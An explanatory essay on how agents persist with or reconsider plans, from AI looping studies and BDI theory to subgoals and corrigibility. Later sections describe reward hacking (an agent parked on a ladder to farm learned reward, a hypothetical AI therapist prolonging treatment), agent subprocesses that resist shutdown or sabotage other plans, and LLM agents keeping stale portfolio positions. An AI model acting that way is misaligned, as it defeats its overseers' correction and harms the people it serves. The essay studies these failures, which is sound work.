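Repeating an action makes sense if chance affects the result or if something has changed since the last try. If neither is true, the action will fail again. AI agents often repeat themselves anyway. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model used the same tool with identical inputs at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. In 119 of 500 failed runs examined for *PrefixGuard* (2026), the agent tried at least twice to correct a problem, but the problem persisted.

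*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. The small language model Qwen3-8B did this in 29.0% of its runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls. When it worked from summaries of its own history, it looped in 57.3% of runs. Across six models working from shortened histories, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one.

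Forgetting explains part of this. The researchers took 300 histories and removed the record of the latest call from a copy of each. Qwen3-8B repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. But it also looped in many runs where it could see its full history, so having a record isn't enough to prevent loops. An agent may also loop because a failed action gives it nothing new to respond to. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests this explanation for an agent solving a mechanical puzzle, where a failed move changes nothing. The agent got stuck in fewer loops when its observations were noisier.

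Loops may be a symptom of failure as well as a cause. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had later got it out of a loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the model's success rate barely changed (25.1% to 25.9%). For the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model may have stopped repeating itself without having anything better to try.

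In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared blocking a repeated action with finding a good alternative. They used Jev, a fast model that picks actions without reasoning in words, and stepped in when it was about to take the same action for a third time in the same observed situation. They checked the situation as well as the action because opening a cupboard again can be useful once something else has changed. One version of the intervention made Jev take its next-best action. Another gave control to a language model for up to two actions, then returned it to Jev.

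| Task | Jev alone | Next-best action | Brief help from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Finding things with a map | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

The last column gives the average for seven language models. On the first two kinds of task, brief help worked almost as well as letting the language model choose every action. In cooking it did about ten percentage points worse, probably because some cooking steps are irreversible and Jev may already have ruined an ingredient by the time it has repeated itself twice.

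## When to keep a plan, reconsider it or drop the end

An agent stuck in a loop persists with one action for too long. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reconsider its decisions whenever something happens. Suppose the traveller has her ticket and is walking to the coach station when she passes a hire-car office, a poster for a new bus service and an empty taxi. She will miss the coach if she stops to compare it with each alternative. But if she never reconsiders her plan, she will keep walking even after hearing that the motorway is closed.

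### What an intention adds to a desire

An intention is a commitment to an action or plan. It guides the agent's later reasoning, and the agent doesn't reconsider it at every moment. Many philosophers have tried to explain intentions as combinations of beliefs and desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions can't be reduced in this way because they have their own role in practical reasoning (as explained in Rao and Georgeff 1991, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*).

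The traveller can want both to be at the meeting and to have a quiet morning at home, without doing anything about either. Once she intends to catch the coach, she has to work out how to reach the coach station by ten. She can ignore options that would stop her getting there, and she can plan on the assumption that she will be on the coach, for example by telling the client when to expect her.

Some philosophers reply that an intention is only a complicated set of beliefs and desires. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani thinks this matters little to someone designing an agent, because the design needs something that does what intentions do, whatever they are made of.

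### A filter and a way past it

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for artificial agents. They wanted to solve the problem that thinking takes time. While an agent compares its options, the world may change in ways that make the comparison useless. Their design works as follows:

1. The agent has some plans that it has adopted but not yet worked out in full. For each gap, a *means-end reasoner* suggests ways to fill it, using a library of recipes for getting things done. It can do this early, but must do it before the gap makes the plan fail.
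2. An *opportunity analyser* watches for changes in the world. It may suggest options that serve none of the agent's current plans, such as a chance to satisfy some other desire or avoid a threat.
3. A *compatibility filter* checks each option against the agent's plans and blocks those that conflict with them.
4. Meanwhile, a *filter override* checks the options for signs that they are important enough to consider anyway. If a blocked option has one of these signs, the agent reopens the intention that conflicts with it.
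5. The agent deliberates about the options that remain. Whatever it chooses becomes part of its plans, and may create new gaps for the means-end reasoner to fill.

The override only reopens a question, so the agent may still decide to keep its original intention.

The filter has to be much quicker than deliberation, so it might check only, for example, whether two activities overlap in time and place. A filter this simple will sometimes let through incompatible options and sometimes block compatible ones. Bratman and colleagues accept that it may be "leaky" or "clogged" in these ways. How much it blocks also depends on how detailed the plans are. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open.

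Suppose the traveller notices twenty alternatives on her walk, and weighing each one properly would take a minute, or twenty minutes in all. If she can check each for conflicts in a second and only two need further thought, she takes two minutes and twenty seconds, but she may overlook a better option among the other eighteen. An agent that could deliberate instantly would have no reason to accept that risk.

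Sometimes an agent discovers that a plan can no longer work. If the plan was a means to a larger end, the means-end reasoner looks for another means to that end. If it wasn't, the agent may still have the desire that led to the plan, and can act on that desire when another opportunity arises.

### When thinking again is worth the time

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders an intention because of a conflicting option, and bold when it keeps the intention anyway. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty screen by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube with her.

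| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was this the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube can be repaired | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube can be repaired but will probably fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, because she ends up with the same plan |
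| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would keep her from important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and would have changed her mind if she had thought about it. She has still done the right thing, since the better tube wouldn't have made up for the time she'd have lost by thinking.

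No override mechanism can get every case right, because one that always detected when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change could make the change without deliberation. Designers therefore have to choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste her time. If different tubes are almost equally good, she should stick with the one she brought. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

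### Three kinds of commitment

An override lets an agent reconsider a plan that still works. A more basic choice is which conditions should end an intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff used the same idea to distinguish three strategies:

- A **blindly committed** agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
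- A **single-minded** agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that it can achieve it.
- An **open-minded** agent keeps the intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

Suppose the traveller learns that every road to the town is closed until evening. If she is blindly committed, she keeps trying to reach the meeting, but a single-minded traveller stops. Now suppose the roads are open, but the client rings to say he has already signed. A single-minded traveller still goes, because she still can. An open-minded traveller stops once she no longer wants to be there. She also stops if the roads are closed, because Rao and Georgeff's agents can have only goals that they believe they can achieve.

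Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by believing it has achieved it, so the result isn't an argument for stubbornness. Rao and Georgeff admit that the result is less useful than one would like, since it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

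An agent can also be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, a combination Rao and Georgeff find particularly interesting. A traveller like this would go home if the client had signed, but she would turn down a free lift as long as the coach could still get her there. Whether that is sensible depends on how often better means turn up and how long they take to assess.

### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

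Researchers have tested such policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by filling holes. As Cariani describes it, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette's original version had the agent push tiles into the holes while new holes appeared at random. They built the agent on the design that Pollack had developed with Bratman and Israel. When it deliberated, it could estimate the value of a hole as

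score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles it needs).

The override was simpler. It reopened the agent's choice if a new hole's score exceeded the current one's by more than a fixed threshold.

Suppose the threshold is five points. The agent is heading for a hole worth 12 points. The hole is four steps away and needs one tile, which is three steps from the hole, so its estimated value is 12/(4 + 6) = 1.2. A hole worth 20 points then appears twelve steps away, with its tile four steps from it. The override makes the agent deliberate again, but the new hole's estimated value is only 20/(12 + 8) = 1, so deliberating doesn't change its target. Next, a hole worth 14 points appears one step away, with its tile one step from it. Its estimated value is 14/(1 + 2), or about 4.7, but it doesn't trigger the override because it is worth only two points more than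 the current hole.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a version of Tileworld to compare policies that decide when to reconsider based on time alone. According to Cariani, their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, and their bold agent reconsidered only after completing its current intention. A third agent reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions, but cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

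A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every hole is ten steps away and has a fixed chance of vanishing at each step. The agent notices that a hole has vanished only when it arrives or stops to look, and looking takes half as long as a step. If the hole is gone, the agent sets off for another one ten steps away. The bold agent never looks on the way, the middling one looks once at the halfway point, and the cautious one looks after every step until it arrives. The table gives the average time, in steps, that each agent needs to fill a hole.

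| Chance that the hole vanishes, per step | Bold | Middling | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 20% | 93.1 | 66.5 | 61.7 |

Each policy is best at one of the three rates. Slower looks would favour the bold agent, and instant looks would favour the cautious one. The calculation leaves out the other benefit of looking, that the agent may find a better hole.

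An agent that doesn't know in advance how fast its world will change can't rely on a fixed policy for when to reconsider its plan. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge therefore let the agent decide as it goes, using a form of metareasoning. The agent deliberates when it expects the improvement in its next step to be worth the time, and otherwise carries on with its plan. In their Tileworld experiments, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. But it had to know the probabilities of different changes in its environment, and these had to stay the same, which Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge is a demanding assumption.

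Cariani discusses a related method in which the agent reconsiders if the hole it is heading for is farther away than a certain threshold. The threshold is the agent's average distance from all locations, divided by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is ten and the estimate is two holes, the threshold is five, so the agent keeps going if its hole is three steps away but reconsiders if it is eight steps away. Cariani objects that this method ignores other things that matter, such as how many points the holes are worth.

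He proposes a more general rule that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect she can judge with almost no effort. The traveller might reconsider the coach if she sees an alternative that would save her at least half an hour or £15. She doesn't need to work out how good the alternative is overall, which would take about as much effort as deliberating.

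This seems a sensible way to build an override, but it can miss an option that is moderately better in several ways. A lift that is twenty minutes faster, £10 cheaper and more comfortable wouldn't meet either of the traveller's conditions. She could lower both thresholds, but then she would more often stop to consider options that turn out to be worse.

### What an end demands

Even an agent that never reconsiders a plan has to fill in its missing steps. Philosophers call the rule behind this means-end coherence. An agent is incoherent if it

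- intends an end,
- believes it will achieve that end only if it intends a certain means, and
- doesn't intend that means.

Suppose the traveller hasn't bought a ticket yet. She is incoherent if she intends to take the coach, believes she can do so only if she intends to buy a ticket, and doesn't intend to buy one. But she isn't incoherent if she doesn't intend to take the coach at all, because she could take a taxi or a slow train instead. The rule covers only means that the agent thinks are necessary.

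The belief also has to be about *intending* the means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes this will inevitably hurt. She doesn't have to intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. An agent also doesn't have to intend every means right away. A new doctoral student who intends to graduate doesn't yet need to intend to submit the final paperwork if she can trust herself to do so later.

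An incoherent agent has three ways out, which Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, illustrates with someone who intends to fly to New York but doesn't intend to buy a plane ticket. The traveller's are similar:

1. She can form the intention to buy a coach ticket.
2. She can drop the end of taking the coach.
3. She can give up the belief that she needs to buy a ticket, perhaps because a colleague has a spare one.

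Coherence alone doesn't determine which she should choose. If she takes the second option, she may still intend to be at the meeting and can look for another means of attending. If she has also run out of acceptable means of attending, she can make the same choice about that end.

### Does a bad end give a reason for its means?

Philosophers disagree about how to state the requirement. On the narrow-scope reading, someone who intends an end and believes that intending a means is necessary is required to intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, the requirement applies to the whole combination:

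Rationality requires that [if one intends E, and believes that one will achieve E only if one intends M, then one intends M].

One can satisfy this by changing any of the three attitudes.

The difference between the narrow-scope and wide-scope readings matters when the end is bad. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow-scope reading implies that he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because he seems to justify the murder just by intending to stay in power. The wide-scope reading allows him to drop that intention instead.

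The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains the problems with this answer. Suppose the ruler can't change either his intention or his belief. Then he can be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend the murder after all.

Bratman replies that people have a reason to be coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he doesn't have this reason to be coherent there. But a ruler who doesn't know that his end is fixed may still deliberate carefully and choose the means, which looks like self-governance. It seems better to question the principle that if someone ought to pursue an end, he ought to take the necessary means. Professor Procrastinate ought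 to write a review, which requires accepting the commission, but it's doubtful that he ought to accept, because he probably won't write the review even if he does.

Another objection is that the wide-scope reading treats the three ways out as equally good. If the traveller stops believing that she needs a ticket because she dislikes paying for one, she becomes coherent for a bad reason. Defenders can reply that she has broken a different rule, to base her beliefs on evidence, which explains why this way out is worse without changing the rule about means. They would still have to answer the further complaint that dropping an end looks more like escaping the requirement than satisfying it.

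Either reading leaves open why coherence matters. Jonathan Way points out that an agent wastes effort if it keeps an end without intending the means, since it goes on monitoring its progress and looking for opportunities. This fits the earlier reason for having a filter. A traveller who still intends to take the coach but never intends to buy a ticket turns down other options for nothing.

### Reasons that depend on a purpose

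Coherence concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White says that whether the agent has any good reason to take the means is a different question. He imagines deciding to turn all the square tiles on his bathroom floor by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. If this decision gave him a reason to take the necessary means, he would have a reason to tear up the tiles, turn them and stick them down again. Since doing those things is achieving the end, he would have given himself a reason for a pointless project just by deciding on it.

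White thinks that when someone has to choose between two good ends, his reasons for taking a means depend on what he intends as well as on the value of the end. Suppose he can spend the afternoon with his friend Gilly, who lives to the north, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Visiting Gilly would be worthwhile, and he can do it only by walking north. But if he has decided on the exhibition, walking north is a waste of time.

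Several philosophers, including Niko Kolodny and Brunero, have tried to solve this problem by treating intentions as predictions. If White intends to see the paintings, he probably won't continue to Gilly's house, so walking north is unlikely to achieve anything. White rejects this solution because it allows bootstrapping again. Suppose he had much stronger reasons to visit Gilly but chose the exhibition anyway. On the predictive view, his bad choice would give him more reason to walk south than north.

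White's own solution is to include the purpose in the action. The value of seeing Gilly gives him a reason to walk north *in order to see Gilly*, but not to walk north for exercise or by mistake on his way to the exhibition. His intention creates no new reasons, but it settles which question he is asking. Once he has decided on the exhibition, he only has to ask which way to walk to get there.

This handles the tiles and the afternoon well, but prediction still seems to matter for Professor Procrastinate. White's principle gives him a reason to accept the commission in order to write the review, but how much that reason counts should surely depend on how likely he is to finish. White objects to people using predictions of what they will do to decide whether they have enough reason to pursue an end they have chosen. He doesn't deny that their intentions help them make such predictions.

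### Starting from what the agent is already doing

The rule of means-end coherence applies to intentions and to necessary means, yet agents spend much of their time pursuing ends by means that aren't necessary. Sergio Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action* offers a theory that covers these cases. As Brunero explains in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, it has five central claims:

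1. Instrumental rationality starts from an end that the agent is intentionally pursuing, not from a desire or an intention.
2. The agent reasons from pursuing the end to pursuing means that are together sufficient for it, or that contribute to it.
3. When the agent realises that it can't achieve all of its ends together, it abandons at least one of those that conflict.
4. The exercise of instrumental rationality is itself an intentional action.
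5. There are no other basic principles.

Tenenbaum concludes that an agent is irrational at least when it pursues an end but knowingly pursues no means sufficient to achieve it.

Brunero argues that the first claim leaves out too much. Suppose someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow and knows he has to register tonight, but doesn't intend to register. He is plainly incoherent, even though he has not yet done anything towards swimming in the race. Tenenbaum could reply that many actions have gaps, as when someone baking a cake stops to check on the cat, and that the swimmer's action may have begun with one. But if the swimmer never does anything about the race, there is no later activity for the gap to belong to. Brunero suggests that the theory should start from intentions about the future as well as from actions, and that this would require few other changes.

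His second criticism concerns sufficient means. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmail would work, but she refuses to use it. Instead, she lobbies committee members and writes a detailed request, though she isn't sure this will succeed. She knowingly forgoes the only means she believes sufficient, yet she doesn't seem irrational.

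Tenenbaum suggests that the end of someone in this position is really to *try* to get a hire, and lobbying is certainly sufficient for that. Brunero thinks this misdescribes what Patty wants. The suggestion also weakens the principle about conflicting ends. Suppose the department chair has to join the hiring committee as soon as the dean approves a hire, and Patty intends to stay off that committee. Getting a hire conflicts with staying off the committee, but trying to get one doesn't, so the theory could no longer explain why she has to give up one of these ends.

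The redescription would also excuse too much. In another version of the story, the mathematics department has offered Patty a post, and she only has to collect the paperwork from its building. She has an intense phobia of the building, so she lobbies the committee instead. If refusing a sufficient means were enough to turn her end into merely trying, she would be as rational as the Patty who refuses to blackmail anyone. Brunero thinks the difference is that only one of them has a good reason to refuse, and Tenenbaum's principles don't cover what makes a reason good.

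The Patty who rejects blackmail can still intend to get a hire because she believes lobbying might work. If she came to believe that only blackmail would work, and still refused to use it, she would have to give up that end.

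## Keeping subgoals tied to the ends they serve

An agent that gives up an end should usually also give up the subgoals it adopted for that end. If the client cancels the meeting while the traveller is walking to the coach station, she no longer has any reason to catch the coach.

### How a subgoal differs from a terminal goal

A subgoal can lapse because the agent has achieved it or can't achieve it. It can also lapse because the agent has achieved the end another way, as when a colleague drives the traveller to the meeting, or because the agent no longer has that end. A terminal goal can't lapse in these last two ways, because it doesn't serve a further end.

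Subgoals also come with limits that nobody needs to state. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, imagine someone who cares about nothing except baking a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, that's fine. But the baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal. If the oven melts just after the baker gets the cocoa, or the eggs break in the rush to the supermarket, that is a problem, because the cake still needs an oven and eggs. Getting cocoa therefore includes an unstated condition that the baker shouldn't make the rest of the cake much harder. (Kenny broke such a condition when he used all his flour on a giant loaf.)

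The limits on how an agent pursues a subgoal cover more when it doesn't know what it will need later. In Wentworth and Lorell's second example, a chef's terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success, and baking a cake for a customer is a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what the next customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them or tells them where the eggs are. Almost every dish needs clean plates and empty counter space, so he leaves these for his colleagues and may even wipe down a counter, whereas a chef who cared only about this cake might take plenty of both.

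This seems right, but the limits come from the end, not the subgoal. They restrain a chef only as long as he remembers what the cake is for and can tell what would get in the way of the other dishes. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, an earlier post by Wentworth, observes that the gaps in people's plans are usually modular. For example, someone can plan to decorate a flat with paintings and decide later how to attach them to the wall. When the parts of a plan depend heavily on each other, working on one without spoiling another is much harder.

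### An agent without terminal goals

Wentworth and Lorell go on to ask whether an agent needs terminal goals at all. They hope that an agent without them would be corrigible, which means roughly that it would let people correct it or switch it off. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent pursuing a subgoal has reason not to make the other subgoals of the same end much harder.
2. If it doesn't know what those other subgoals will be, it has reason to protect whatever is useful for many of them, and to act in ways that others can predict and see.
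3. Some things are useful for almost any end (the convergent instrumental goals), so these limits are much the same whatever the end is.
4. An agent that respects them will therefore mostly stay out of other agents' way, even if those agents have different ends.
5. A general-purpose mind has to handle subgoals anyway, so its top-level goals could be of the same kind, with no terminal goal above them.

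The first two steps describe the restaurant well, but the fourth has a problem, because the chefs all want the restaurant to succeed. As a commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out, two agents who know they share an end will want to coordinate anyway. The commenter also expected an agent with only instrumental goals to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone with other ends. The reply was that the agent would build such things only where they didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of ends, and would leave them easy for others to use.

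That reply works only for those whose needs the agent considers. Another commenter noted that a chef's limits do little to keep the kitchen livable for cockroaches. Protecting what is useful for almost any end doesn't protect the particular things people care about, and somebody still has to decide whose subgoals the agent should avoid disrupting.

The limits may also be hard to state. A rule that every action must be reversible would stop an agent from cracking an egg, while a looser rule would leave loopholes. Unlike an employee, this agent has no boss to ask when it is in doubt. Wentworth and Lorell don't expect hard rules. They suggest that the limits might resemble property rights, with an agent compensating other projects for whatever it takes from them. Even so, an agent sometimes has good reason to disrupt other subgoals. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops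 the others from cooking, but this may be the best thing for the restaurant.

In a war, every subgoal has to withstand an enemy's attempts to ruin it, and weapons destroy much besides their targets. An agent that had become far more powerful than everyone else would not need to keep others' projects intact to succeed at its own.

It is also unclear what such an agent would be trying to do. One commenter pictured goals as points on a diagram, with an arrow from each subgoal to the goal it serves, so that a terminal goal has no arrow leaving it. If there are finitely many goals and every one has an arrow leaving it, the arrows must form a circle somewhere. For example, the agent might want A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A, which doesn't explain why it should want either.

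Wentworth and Lorell present the proposal as a research direction and haven't yet worked out the limits mathematically. The observation about subgoals doesn't depend on the proposal. The restaurant example doesn't show that the good behaviour would continue once the restaurant's success no longer mattered to anyone.

### Subprocesses that don't stop

A subgoal can persist after it stops serving its purpose if the part of the agent pursuing it doesn't notice the change. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer plex, gives the example of an agent that wants caffeine, settles on coffee, and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the parent process decides on tea. The coffee subprocess should then stop, instead of sabotaging the tea or continuing to push the agent to walk to a coffee shop.

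But an agent with a goal normally tries to reach it, so an agent-like subprocess may not stop. In plex's account, the parent can *manage* the subprocess by restricting what it may consider, making it report what it is doing, and keeping the power to change it or shut it down. Alternatively, the parent can select a subprocess that already values honesty and cooperation, and *trust* it. Most subprocesses fall somewhere between fully managed and fully unmanaged, and plex thinks this spectrum describes what people mean by instrumental and terminal goals better than a sharp division does.

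To block a few bad actions, a manager often has to rule out many good ones, which is why people advise against micromanaging. If the coffee subprocess may never suggest leaving the building, it can't suggest the excellent café next door. Trusting subprocesses avoids this problem but requires some way of telling which ones can be trusted.

It is doubtful that human minds contain such subprocesses. Several commenters on *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* think that people mostly pursue subgoals one at a time. In their view, a person has a single planner whose current goal changes, and other goals compete for its attention but don't make their own plans. One commenter quoted an example from another post, whose author wanted pizza while trying to save money and felt tempted to buy it very quickly to avoid noticing the cost. This may be the same planner working for each goal in turn, though it looks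 like one goal scheming against the other.

A single planner could still damage its other goals while it concentrates on one, but people seem to have some protection against this. Someone trying to remember to buy food will consider tying a string round a finger, but won't consider making themselves vomit so that they are hungrier in the shop. Wentworth thinks any capable mind must have some such protection. In a 2026 exchange below Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Wentworth argued that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them up and passing the pieces to copies of the same problem-solver. If the copies kept taking each other over, he argued, the system would be useless for complicated problems.

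Byrnes replied with the example of someone who needs to dry a wet sweater in ten minutes to look nice that evening. The hottest dryer setting would dry the sweater in time but shrink it. The person rejects that setting, he says, because the larger goal stays at the back of their mind, much as the rest of a painting affects how someone sees the part they are looking at. Wentworth answered that drying the sweater might take attention away from the larger goal, and that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but thinks people usually notice afterwards that they haven't got what they wanted, and learn from it.

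They are probably both right about people, who remember their purposes most of the time but forget them often enough to need reminding. But even if Wentworth is right that the parts of a mind must not interfere with each other, that applies only to parts that serve the same end. It doesn't follow that the mind would treat other people the same way.

AI agents can drop a subgoal and still keep what they collected for it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. They told each model to minimise emissions first, as an instrumental goal, and then to maximise profit once a threshold had passed, which the model had to notice for itself. Most of the newer models noticed it, and most of those then followed the profit goal fairly closely.

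The models did worse when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had pursued the first goal for too long. After a first phase of 32 steps, most still identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps, though one other model also did so when the first phase lasted 16 steps. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) had also found that models drifted further from their main goal after longer instrumental phases.

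Menon and colleagues ran each test only ten times, with models from 2025 or earlier. In a related test, they found that clearer instructions reduced the problem for some models. Still, the failure is easy to overlook. When a subgoal lapses, the agent may have to undo some of its effects as well as stop pursuing it. If the traveller's meeting is cancelled, she should stop walking to the coach station and also ask for her money back.

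### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

In these cases, the agent had the right end but lost track of it. An agent can also have the wrong end from the start because its designers rewarded it for the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the results can be in a Markov decision process with only three states.

```
common --(chance ε)--> instrumental goal --> terminal goal
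   ^                                              |
   +----------------------------------------------+
```

The reward is 0 in the common state. An agent that tries to move on from there succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, so it waits 1/ε steps on average. The reward is −1 at the instrumental goal, where the agent can either stay or move on. The terminal goal gives a large reward, *M*, and the agent then returns to the common state.

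The best policy is always to move on. Each round then takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns *M* − 1, so the average reward per step is

*r*\* = ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

If ε = 0.01 and *M* = 100, this is 99/102, or about 0.97. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which earns −1 at every step.

Suppose the designers make one mistake and give the agent a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under this proxy reward, an agent that always moves on earns an average of (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03, per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, earning the highest possible proxy reward but the lowest possible true reward.

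Designers wouldn't make exactly this mistake by chance, but they might well make it by confusing reward with value. The *reward* of a state is what the agent gets for being in it. Its *value*, *V*\*, also includes what the agent can expect afterwards if it acts optimally. More precisely, it is the expected sum of all rewards from then on, after subtracting the average *r*\* from each. A proxy reward *r̂* conflates the two if there are numbers *c* > 0, *k* and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

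*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*\*.

The left-hand side allows for rescaling the proxy, which doesn't change the best policy. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent's reward for a state is the state's value. The table uses the same example, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | Reward | Value | Proxy reward at β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
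| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal is an unpleasant state, but it is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is one step away from it. Mixing in just 5% of that value raises the state's proxy reward from −1 to 3.9. An agent then earns 3.9 per step by staying there, compared with about 1.02 by always moving on.

In this example, a degree of conflation just above 2% makes the worst policy look best. For small ε and large *M*, staying earns roughly β*M* − 1 per step under the proxy, and moving on earns roughly ε*M*. So staying looks better once β exceeds about ε + 1/*M*.

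Marklund and colleagues' main theorem extends this result, within the three-state example, to any minimum degree of conflation β₀, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best by the proxy earns the worst possible true average, −1. Their proof shows that *M* > 9/β₀² and ε < β₀/3 are sufficient. For β₀ = 5%, that means *M* above 3,600 and ε below 1/60, although the table shows a much smaller *M* can be enough.

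Two features of the environment produce this result:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Because of the first feature, even a huge reward at the terminal goal adds little to the average. The second gives the agent a place to collect a small proxy reward at every step. If the agent could leave the common state after an average of two steps instead of 100, staying at the instrumental goal would look best only if β were above 58%.

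### How learning from people's choices causes the mistake

Designers often have an AI system learn its reward function from people's choices, but choices reflect value as well as reward. In Marklund and colleagues' example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the first case, a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often. In the second, it would look for healthier ice cream.

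In a common method, people choose between two short sequences of states, and researchers assume that the chance of choosing one depends on how much more reward it contains than the other. But people also care about where a sequence ends, so Marklund and colleagues model the chooser as comparing the rewards along each sequence plus the value of its last state.

Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state. The reward for the starting state is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The learning method does not model value, so it attributes the whole difference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the method completely conflates reward with value, learning a reward equal to *V*\* plus a constant.

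In the three-state example, complete conflation always makes the worst policy look best if

*M* > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

For ε = 0.01, the terminal reward only has to exceed about 1.01. If people compare longer sequences, the method learns some mixture of reward and value instead, but the earlier theorem shows that a small share of value can cause the same damage.

These theorems cover one very simple environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for future work. They expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorems also describe an agent that fully optimises its proxy forever, without anyone correcting it.

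Something similar has happened in video games, however. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it could collect the learned reward for being near the key indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped that reward.

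An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might fail in the same way. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake might repeat it forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. A company would probably notice and fix this hypothetical failure, but the fix might cover only that exercise, and the system could then get stuck on another.

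### When wanting the means does no harm

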